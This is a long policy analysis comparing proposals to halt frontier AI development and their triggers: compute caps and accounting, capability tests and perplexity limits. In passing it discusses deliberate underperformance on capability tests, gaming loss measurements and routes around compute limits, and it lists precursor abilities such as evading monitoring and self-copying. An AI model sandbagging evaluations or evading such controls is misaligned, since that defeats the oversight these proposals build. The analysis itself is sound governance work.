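Phase 2 of A Narrow Path includes a "metrology" of intelligence, a science of measuring it, which is meant to eventually give governments something better than these proxies. Miotti compares the present to the time before thermometers, when people could feel that one pot of water was hotter than another but had no scale. AI researchers likewise have no scale for predicting when a model will code or persuade as well as a person.

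With a proper scale, regulators could find the level at which AI becomes able to overpower humanity, subtract a safety margin and forbid any system above that limit. A developer could calculate where a model would fall on the scale before training it. Miotti would combine this with formal verification, in which a mathematical proof shows that software satisfies a precise specification. He says engineers use such methods for military helicopters and nuclear plants, and suggests starting with proofs about an AI's core components under stated assumptions.

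Docker was sceptical, saying that inventors often build a product first and understand it later, as they did with the steam engine. Miotti answered that engineers can learn from an exploding factory because the rest of the world survives it, but that there might be no second attempt with superintelligence. This is a good argument for wanting the theory first, but it doesn't show that the theory is attainable. Intelligence may be many skills that improve at different rates, in which case no single scale would show where the danger begins.

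Because of the order of the phases, regulators would have to enforce the Phase 0 bans for years before they had the instrument that would make those bans precise. Miotti proposes starting with rough tests, such as the comparison with remote workers, and improving them.

### Three properties in Keep the Future Human

Aguirre published Keep the Future Human in March 2025, five months after A Narrow Path, which he says he would also endorse. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he calls the earlier plan more centralised than his own and says it would take even more political will. A Narrow Path relies on categorical prohibitions, while he prefers restrictions that tighten by degrees.

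Aguirre distinguishes AI development that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general-purpose AI that they must manage. He wants the definition of prohibited development to be as crisp as possible, so he bases that ban on computation alone. The rules for everything else depend on a system's autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define strong autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps or take complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. Self-driving cars and financial trading bots have it, but GPT-4 does not. Strong generality means that a system has a wide range of uses, can do things it wasn't specifically trained to do, and can learn new tasks. GPT-4 qualifies, but AlphaFold does not. Strong intelligence means matching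 human experts at whatever the system does best or, if it is a general system, across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 qualify, but GPT-4 does not.

Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine all three properties, which he calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). If one property is missing, people keep some control. A self-driving car can't decide to design a virus. A highly intelligent general system that only answers questions needs somebody to act on its answers. A limited assistant can act on its own, but it isn't capable enough to overcome the experts who would have to stop it.

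Of the three properties, intelligence is probably the easiest to test, because testers can give the same work to human experts. Autonomy is harder, since the definition includes systems that somebody could easily make autonomous. A model that only answers questions may become an agent once a programmer connects it to a web browser and runs it in a loop, so testers would have to build such tools and try them. The appendixes give examples of generality but don't specify a number of tasks or level of performance, so a developer whose system is near the line could argue that it is general or that it isn't.

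### Counting the computation behind an output

A developer could evade a cap on computation by training a huge model, using it to write the training data for a much smaller one, and declaring only the second run. Aguirre's method of compute accounting is designed to prevent this.

The accountant starts with a single output of a model, such as a paragraph of text, and includes every digital computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. This "compute causal graph" contains the operations that generated the output, the model's training and the preparation of its data. If another AI produced some of the data, the graph also contains that AI's training, and so on. The tracing stops where a human has significantly changed the input. In doubtful cases, the accountant should count the computation.

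Aguirre derives three quantities from this graph. A model's *Training Compute* is all the computation that went into the model, and *Output Compute* is all the computation that went into one of its outputs. The *Inference Compute Rate* measures how fast the model is working. For two successive outputs with Output Compute *C*₁ and *C*₂ that appear at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, the rate is (*C*₂ − *C*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁), in FLOP per second.

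Suppose a company trains a large model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, uses 10²⁶ FLOP to generate text with it, and then trains a small model on that text with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual method counts only the last step, so the small model's total is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Aguirre counts all three steps, which brings the total to 1.05 × 10²⁷ FLOP and puts the small model over his cap. He also includes earlier compute when a company trains an existing model further, so starting from an existing model doesn't reset the count.

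The exceptions for human judgement are less secure. If the company's staff rewrote the large model's text, the model's computation might drop out of the total, depending on whether the accountant considered the changes significant. Discarded attempts also don't count if a human chose to discard them. A company could train ten models with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, keep the best, and declare a tenth of the computation it had used. Because the exception wouldn't apply if a program made the choice, companies would have a reason to get an employee's signature on decisions a program had made.

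Many ordinary web pages also now contain AI-written text, so a literal accounting of almost any new model's training compute would include the compute used to train ChatGPT and its competitors. For a model that learns from human-created data, the appendixes allow the total training compute that developers customarily report. A working standard would need a similar allowance for data that is mostly human-created.

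Keep the Future Human's accounting method also covers AI that helps build other AI. If GPT-4 wrote code for GPT-5's training run, changing that code could have changed GPT-5, so GPT-4's training compute would count toward GPT-5's total unless humans had substantially revised the code. A Narrow Path forbids such help outright, while Keep the Future Human counts it against the compute cap. Counting the help avoids having to decide how much is considerable, but a company well below the cap could let its models do a great deal of AI research.

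### The caps and the chips that enforce them

Keep the Future Human sets an initial cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the computation behind any AI output, a thousand times MIRI's limit on training. As of March 2025, no developer had used that much. A separate cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second limits how fast an AI system may run, because a model that is legal to train could still become dangerous if it ran fast enough. That speed is the peak of about 100,000 H100s, which could reach the 10²⁷ FLOP cap in roughly four months. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, beginning with good-faith quarterly estimates.

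The plan isn't quite consistent about what the larger cap covers. The chapter applies it to all the computation behind an output, which would include any long reasoning before the model answers, but the list of prohibited systems in the appendixes applies it to training. The speed limit has a similar ambiguity. The appendixes approximate a model's speed by the total speed of the cluster that runs it, so a popular chatbot might exceed the limit even if its thousands of copies were answering unrelated questions.

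Enforcement would rely on security features in the chips. A "governor", by default the company that sold them, could license a certain amount of computation at a time and withhold permission for more. It could limit the size of a cluster by restricting which chips can connect to each other. It could also check where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be less than 300 kilometres away. Aguirre suggests chips could require signatures from several governors, which would let rival countries share control.

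He sees it as an advantage that the authorities could do all this from usage data, without access to the models or their training data. An international agency could enforce the caps without running any capability tests, but it would learn nothing about what the models could do.

Keep the Future Human gives an example sequence of steps that ends with the creation of the agency. The US government first asks companies to stop runs that might exceed the cap, and tells other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't take similar steps. Within about a year, it requires registration and controls on the hardware. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips then negotiate an agreement and create the agency, which receives reports directly from the chips. The agency sets the limits in discussion with the member countries, which make the limits binding through their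 own laws.

The agency could lower the cap as algorithms improve, but the sequence includes no tests like those in MIRI's draft for detecting such improvements. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to fall to 10²⁶ in about two and a half years to have the same effect. He concedes that computation might eventually become largely irrelevant, and that governments would then need a system based on risk or capability.

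### Liability and its exemptions

Aguirre acknowledges that a cap as high as 10²⁷ FLOP probably won't prevent AGI. Because new regulation takes years, he would begin by making it legally risky for companies to build AGI. Anyone who created or operated a system with all three properties would face strict liability, so they would have to pay for the harm it caused even if nobody had been careless. The liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of the companies responsible, which would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and could face criminal penalties in the worst cases.

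Developers could return to ordinary liability through a safe harbour, an exemption for systems shown to be weak, narrow or passive, or else safe and controllable. A passive system is one that could do little without direct human involvement, even after modest modification. The developer would bear the burden of proof and write a safety case, which a government agency or an auditor approved by the agency would judge.

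The proposal also includes a safe harbour for systems that use little computation. The limit would be at least ten times below the caps, so no higher than 10²⁶ FLOP and 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, and the developer would only have to supply credible estimates. This would be easy to administer, but a company that built an autonomous, general, expert-level system with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be exempt from strict liability without anyone having tested the system. The exemption would most benefit companies with the most efficient algorithms.

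Liability also works poorly against the largest risks, because nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe. Aguirre agrees that it is ultimately the wrong tool for these risks. He wants judges to be able to halt training or use that endangers the public, and he expects regulation to take over when it is ready.

### What each risk tier requires

The regulation would sort AI into five tiers, with rules for training and for deployment.

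| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below an authorised level, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | National authority approves a safety and security plan | Safety case that guarantees the risk limit, and shows among other things that people can control the system and switch it off |
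| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Prohibited | Prohibited |

GPT-4 would be in RT-1, since it is general but neither autonomous nor expert. An expert system for virology should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive. The audits in RT-2 would include red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm, both with ordinary access and with access to the model's internal workings. Keep the Future Human adds that models with public weights should get no exemption, and that assessors should assume users will remove any safeguard they can.

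Aguirre's plan is therefore less strict about AGI than about superintelligence. Only RT-4 systems are prohibited for everyone, until countries agree to lift the cap. A company may build and release an RT-3 system if it can guarantee that the risk is bounded. Nobody can currently give that guarantee for a highly capable system, so the rule would be close to a ban if regulators insisted on a real guarantee.

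One problem with the training rules, which the compute caps avoid, is that a developer has to know the tier before the model exists. Suppose a company registers a run as RT-2 because it expects an expert, general system that only answers questions. Halfway through, the model proves able to carry out long tasks alone. It now belongs in RT-3, so the company should have obtained approval before training started. Tests on unfinished versions of the model would reveal the change, but the tiers don't require any. Aguirre warns in the chapter against the general danger of building a system first and deciding afterwards whether it is deeply unsafe.

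### One model under three plans

The plans would treat the same training run very differently. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model will be autonomous, general and as good as human experts. MIRI's draft would ban the run because of its size, whatever the model's abilities. ControlAI's licensing scheme would require a training licence and a safety case, and the company would lose both the licence and the model if it violated one of the four bans. Aguirre's plan would require the company to report the run and meet the RT-3 requirements, but it would not face strict liability.

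If better algorithms let the company build the same model with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, MIRI's draft would allow it to do so without telling anyone. ControlAI's bans and Aguirre's tiers would still apply, because they depend on what the model can do. But the training run would be too small to require a compute-based licence or report, so the authorities would have to find the model before they could test it.

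| | MIRI's draft agreement | A Narrow Path, with ControlAI's brief | Keep the Future Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Superintelligence; training above 10²⁴ FLOP; some AI research | Superintelligence; AI that improves AI, can break out or is unbounded | Models above 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP per second; AGI without a safety guarantee |
| Main trigger | Computation in a training run | A prohibited capability or use; for licences, computation or beating remote workers | Computation for the ban; autonomy, generality and intelligence for other rules |
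| Who tests | Coalition Technical Body | Developer supplies evidence; third-party inspectors and national regulators judge it | Developer supplies a safety case; independent auditors test; national authority approves |
| When | During a declared run and after it | Before, during and after development | Mainly before deployment; RT-3 also needs approval before training |
| What follows from a bad result | A pause, or tighter limits for everyone | Developer removes or constrains the ability; otherwise loss of licence, deletion or prosecution | No permission to deploy; strict liability if no exemption applies; possible court order to stop |
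| Who can overrule the tester | The United States or China, by veto | Courts, in borderline cases of AI improving AI | The national authority, which decides whether to accept the audit |

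## Compute accounting and capability tests as triggers for a halt

All three plans tie some of their rules to computation and others to what a model can do. Compute accounting, which means measuring, declaring and checking how much computation an AI system uses, makes it possible to block a training run before it begins. A capability test can be run only once a model exists, but it measures something much closer to the danger. Drafters of a halt agreement have to decide which consequences each should trigger.

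### Five criteria

| | Training computation | Capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Available before training | Yes, from the plan for the run | No, only as a forecast |
| Ease of measurement | Arithmetic on chips, speed and time | Skilled work for every new model |
| Agreement between rivals | Easy on the count, harder on the limit | Hard on the tasks, the method and the limit |
| Ways to cheat | Hidden chips, split or relabelled runs | Deliberate underperformance |
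| Closeness to the danger | Indirect | More direct |

The main advantage of compute as a trigger is that an inspector can calculate the total before a training run starts, because the developer has to plan how many chips the run will use and for how long.

Researchers can sometimes forecast a model's test scores before training it. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) describes using a series of small models to forecast the scores of two larger ones. One had 7 billion weights and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion weights and was trained on 5 trillion. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, those runs took about 1.7 × 10²³ and 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so MIRI's draft would allow them with approval. The forecasts were within 2 points on four of eight standard tests, but off by an average of 6.9 points on the other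 four. If the legal limit were a score of 50%, a forecast of 45% with an error of that size would not show whether the model would stay under the limit.

Those tests included sets of multiple-choice questions, and answering them is very different from running a research project. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) checked six methods of forecasting AI agents' capabilities against past results. Some of the methods used only computation or release date. Such forecasts could help inspectors choose which proposed training runs to examine closely. But a government would have good grounds to complain if one of its companies were denied a training run because of a forecast.

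Computation is also easier to measure than capability. An inspector multiplies the number of chips by their speed and by how long they ran, and can compare the result with the data centre's power use. Capability testers, however, need new tasks whenever models become too capable for the old ones. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, is finding this difficult: Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

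Rival governments could agree on a FLOP count and still disagree about the limit. Scholefield and colleagues list four proposed thresholds for starting international oversight, which span a factor of ten thousand. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil chose 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵. A capability threshold would give negotiators more to disagree about, because they would have to settle which abilities count, which tasks represent them, what tools the model may use and what score is too high.

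To cheat on a compute limit, a country usually needs hidden chips, with buildings and electricity to run them. Cheating on a capability test requires no hidden facilities, because the developer or the model can underperform on purpose. A company could also evade a compute limit by calling forbidden work something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to prevent this by limiting all the computation a company spends on making AI more capable, not just its training runs. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities, and on which experts would largely agree. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would leave no computation for safety research.

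Compute is therefore the more practical trigger on four of the five criteria. But governments fear what a model can do, and how that relates to the number of operations used in training changes every year.

### How fast a compute limit goes out of date

MIRI's drafters chose sixteen H100s as the largest cluster that may stay unmonitored, partly because it fits their training limits. A run takes

time = *C* / (*n* × *s* × *u*),

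where *C* is the total computation in FLOP, *n* is the number of chips, *s* is the peak speed of each chip and *u* is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. In 8-bit precision, which stores numbers more coarsely than the common 16-bit format, an H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 50% utilisation, sixteen of them reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. In 16-bit precision, both runs would take twice as long. The draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer can't halve its declared total by changing the format.

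Someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could therefore pass the reporting threshold in a week but would need two years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues think that wait is impractical enough to deter people.

Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given ability. If that amount falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now will take 10²⁴ / 3*ᵗ* FLOP after *t* years. It will take 10²² FLOP when 3*ᵗ* = 100, after ln 100 / ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years.

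| Years from now | Computation needed for the same ability | Time on sixteen H100s | H100s needed to finish in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 8 months | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days | 0.6 |
| 4.2 | 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 0.16 |

If training methods kept improving, one H100 could do the work of sixteen after about two and a half years. After a little over four years, anyone could train a model that MIRI's draft would ban today, without having to report it. This is why the draft bans research on better training methods as well as large training runs.

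Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2. Another discovery of that size would shorten a two-year run on sixteen H100s to about 100 days. Governments would have less warning of such a jump than of a steady threefold decline.

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, and more recent evidence suggests that progress has since sped up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from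 1.1 to 2.9 times across analyses, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies.

METR measured test performance, not computation saved, so its estimate doesn't translate directly into a new annual rate. As a rough guide, if algorithmic progress has also doubled in pace, the computation needed for a given ability falls ninefold each year, and the 4.2 years shrink to 2.1. The extremes of METR's range give 1.4 and 3.8 years.

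Negotiators would have to schedule reviews often enough to keep up with the fall in the computation needed for a given capability. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil would review their threshold at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest doing so as often as every couple of months. If the computation needed falls threefold a year, a limit would become three times too lenient between annual reviews, but only about 20% too lenient between reviews held every two months. If it falls ninefold a year, those figures become nine times and 44%.

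### What the training count leaves out

Even a perfectly adjusted training limit would miss some ways to gain capability. Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025) that laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were largely based on the assumption that more initial training was the path to more advanced AI. Companies were already turning to reasoning models, which do much more computation while answering.

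A model with 100 billion weights uses roughly two operations per weight for each fragment of text it writes, so writing a million fragments while reasoning about a hard problem takes about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Five million such problems would take 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the largest training run MIRI's draft allows, and none of it would count as training. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem, but thought in 2025 that their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon. The speed limit in Keep the Future Human would restrict this kind of use, but only for very large clusters.

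Post-training is another gap, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capabilities. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on this index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers started focusing on reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

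MIRI's draft sets a separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which should prevent the largest of these improvements. But sixteen H100s at the speed assumed above would reach the ceiling in 73 days. Their owner would have to report the run, but nobody monitors clusters of that size, so a dishonest owner could spend those 73 days improving a downloaded model in secret.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can be a loophole in a compute limit. Keep the Future Human closes it by adding the compute used to train the larger model to the smaller model's total. MIRI's count leaves it open, because Scher and colleagues define a training run as a process that optimises a model's weights. If a company had DeepSeek-R1 write the text for a new model and then trained that model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, the declared run would be under the limit. Inspectors would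 see the text and could reject the method, because the whitelist covers ways of generating data, but they could not detect the distillation from the FLOP count alone.

### Models that already exist

In August 2025, MIRI's drafters were willing to leave existing models in use because these did not "obviously seem capable enough" to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence. Inspectors could then focus on detecting the creation of new models, which is much easier than checking what existing ones are doing. Evidence from 2026 makes that judgement about capability hard to maintain.

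METR's staff spent 11 weeks, between August and October 2026, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They examined performance data for released and unreleased models, computation and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica reports that they tentatively concluded that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so the same speed-up may not apply to messier work.

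Anthropic's safety policy defines a threshold of dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

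A less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic may have benefited late from the same training methods as OpenAI. A post about the METR assessment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a page the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist still updates, points out that OpenAI's progress doubled in speed in 2024. This happened when the company introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited AI researchers for it. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed about a year later.

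This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well. METR also thought that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger part in late 2025. The disagreement is about what has kept progress fast since then, and only people who have seen the redacted evidence are well placed to judge it.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that additional AI labour has roughly doubled the speed of progress despite a shortage of computing power for experiments, but still thinks the shortage could slow progress later. A secret project during a halt would have fewer chips than Anthropic has today, so a shortage could slow it more.

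This evidence shows that running existing models can probably speed up the research a halt agreement would forbid, though it does not show that a model can run an AI laboratory by itself. By the drafters' argument, a government that adopted MIRI's draft now should therefore plan to control the use of AI as well as its training.

AI assistance also makes the research ban harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect to verify compliance largely through interviews, whistleblowers and records of where researchers work. This is feasible because relatively few people have the necessary skills. If models do much of the work, a secret project needs fewer people, so there are fewer who could report it.

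A rule on use would need its own trigger, such as the share of AI research that AI performs. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish this share, along with measures of how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates computation. Outside evaluators working inside the company would monitor the figures. Another possible trigger is a capability test of existing models, which would show what they could do for a government that broke the agreement. The two measures complement each other, since an honest company's records reveal little about how a cheating company would use the same model.

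### The case for a capability trigger

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which judgements about capability and risk would trigger a halt. Training above a compute threshold would bring strict oversight rather than a ban. Auditors would examine the model, the developer's information security and how the company is run. An international network of national AI institutes could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

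The treaty uses computation only to select which models to scrutinize, so a large but harmless model could go ahead. Governments would give up less than under MIRI's draft, which makes the treaty easier to accept for anyone who doubts that catastrophe is near. The institutes could also respond to dangers nobody foresaw when the parties signed.

It is less clear how the institutes would decide. The treaty's supporters have suggested that a developer might be allowed to continue if it showed that the chance of losing control was below, for instance, 0.002% a year, which they describe as the standard for nuclear reactors. No capability test can produce such a number. Even if testers could safely risk losing control over and over, they would need about 150,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in 50,000. In practice, the institutes would have to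 rely on expert judgement.

Critics object that a conditional treaty lets companies race toward dangerous AI and assumes that governments can stop them just before they reach it. Supporters reply that governments won't accept a pause today, when AI has much to offer and the missing steps to human-level AI may take a long time. They also argue that a breakthrough could make dangerous AI possible within a few months of training, so the rules must be in place beforehand. An agreement that already had inspectors could react faster than diplomats starting from nothing.

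The reply is convincing about politics but not about timing. METR needed 11 weeks to study one company. The pseudonymous commentator gw estimates in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that two recent generations of OpenAI's models were five or six months apart. An institute working at METR's speed would spend nearly half of that time on a single assessment, and governments would then need time to act on it. The model that caused the alarm would also still exist during a pause, and thieves could steal it or its owner could secretly use it.

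The institutes could allow for this by setting the trigger earlier, for example by ordering a pause when AI can do half of an AI researcher's work instead of waiting for signs that people could lose control. But a trigger with a wide safety margin would stop many models that are not yet dangerous, which the treaty is meant to avoid. If the institutes wanted a margin as wide as MIRI's, the two plans would differ mainly in who had to prove what.

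### Perplexity as a third yardstick

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began a public dispute about another way to set limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies base shared safety standards on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

To measure perplexity, testers give a model text that was not in its training data and record the probability *p* it assigned to each fragment that came next. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the correct fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. Developers measure perplexity after initial training, before any reinforcement learning.

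OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki expects the next set of abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. Companies would agree not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the general idea a week later. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want agreed limits on superintelligence, with safeguards required before each further step.

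Perplexity can reflect algorithmic progress that a FLOP count misses. If a company finds a better algorithm and trains a stronger model with the same computation, the FLOP count stays the same but perplexity falls. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes a METR employee making a similar point. Testers can also measure perplexity on an unfinished model, without setting up long tasks or finding the best prompts.

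METR analysed the figures for 13 OpenAI models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

gw thinks METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of computing power available. If so, the steep fall is a one-off recovery. The philosopher Toby Ord has also suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that its test text is small. For someone designing a limit, the lesson is much the same either way. A company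 can approach a fixed loss limit slowly for years and then cross it within months, so annual measurements would be too infrequent.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's own loss figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast a model's strength after initial training. Kaplan's main objection to using loss as a limit is that it does not account for reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) lists several OpenAI models with their losses and scores on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

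| Model | Loss after initial training | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement that banned any model with a loss below 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.

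The history of OpenAI's models supports this objection. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During that period, Epoch AI's capability index began to rise nearly twice as fast, so a perplexity limit would have missed most of the progress.

Kaplan also argues that companies could manipulate the figure by changing how they organise training or format the test. Under a limit, a company would want its model to look worse than it is. If the test text were code, for example, the company could leave most code out of initial training and add it after the measurement.

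Kaplan's remaining objection is that a cap on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Anthropic considers a possibly more dangerous path. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time before the limit rises to find better ways to train models. MIRI's draft would forbid that research, but a voluntary agreement between companies would not.

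Rivals would also struggle to compare their results. Each company measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare only how fast the figures fall. According to The Rupture Brief, neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, while Kaplan suggests independent testers and evaluators inside the companies. For a halt agreement, an international verifier could test all models on one secret text and calculate the loss per character, because companies divide text into fragments differently. The verifier would still need access to each model, as it would for a capability test.

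Even a perfect measurement of loss would not show which abilities a model has. MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve. Pachocki can say that mathematical discoveries began at about 0.76 because they have already happened. A limit at 0.70, like one at 10²⁴ FLOP, would be based on a guess about what comes next. Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

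### A combination of triggers

A compute limit should decide which training runs are illegal. It is the only one of these measures that inspectors can apply before a dangerous model exists, and it needs the least trust between rivals. Negotiators would have to set it low and review it every few months, and they would need a separate limit for post-training. They should also count the compute used to generate training text with other models.

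Capability tests should be able to stop a run below the compute limit, but a low score should not make a run above it legal. A model that completes a month of AI research on its own clearly has that ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers chose the wrong tasks or that the model performed below its ability. Under this rule, governments do not have to trust each other's reassuring results, and developers gain less from cheating because a low score never allows them a larger run.

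Tests of existing models should trigger limits on their use. If a model trained before the agreement can do much of an AI researcher's work, its owner should have to run it in a monitored facility and keep records of any work on AI. This is the weakest part of the combination, because inspectors have no proven way to tell forbidden research from ordinary programming, and nobody can recall weights that are already public. The longer governments wait to sign an agreement, the more such models the agreement will have to cover.

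Loss would be most useful for deciding when to inspect. In a declared run, inspectors know how much computation the developer has used and which techniques are on the whitelist, so they can estimate what the loss should be. Suppose a Chinese company is training a model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and halfway through, the loss is far lower than other models reached after the same amount of computation. The company may have cleaner data, or it may be using a forbidden algorithm. Inspectors would examine the code and test the checkpoint before letting the run continue. If the model proved dangerous, the run would stop, and the parties would lower the compute limit for everyone.

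Governments that reject a ban could begin with a version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, provided it requires them to register chips and declare training runs from the start. They should also agree in advance on the compute limit that would apply if the institutes ordered a pause. Otherwise they would have to negotiate the limit during the emergency, when the country with the best model would have the most to lose by stopping.

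## Whether tests can detect a prohibited capability or show its absence

To stop a training run, a capability test must identify a dangerous model. MIRI's legal definition describes the danger as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can test that ability by letting a model try. A simulation would settle little, because a model that failed in it might only have lacked an opportunity that the real world offers.

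The everyday definition of superintelligence is no easier to use. A tester could show that an AI falls short of it by finding one cognitive task that people still do better, but an AI that is worse than people at one task, such as writing poetry, may still be dangerous.

Testers therefore look for precursors, which are abilities that an AI would probably have before people lost control of it. The usual ones are automating AI research, breaking into computer networks, copying itself to other machines and working alone for long periods. Scher and colleagues care most about the automation of AI research. They want a halt before any AI can do this, because such an AI might produce substantially superhuman successors within months or a few years.

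None of these abilities is necessary for a catastrophe. For example, an AI doesn't need to hack anything if its owner has given it every password. A model that fails all the tests could therefore still be dangerous. But governments have a good reason to stop if a model passes several of them.

### Automating AI research

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, from October 2026, tests whether an AI can carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to invent a new post-training method. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the researchers' paper or had internet access. Each could use 3,000 GPU-hours (equivalent to one chip running for 3,000 hours), and had to find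 ideas, write code, run experiments and decide when to stop.

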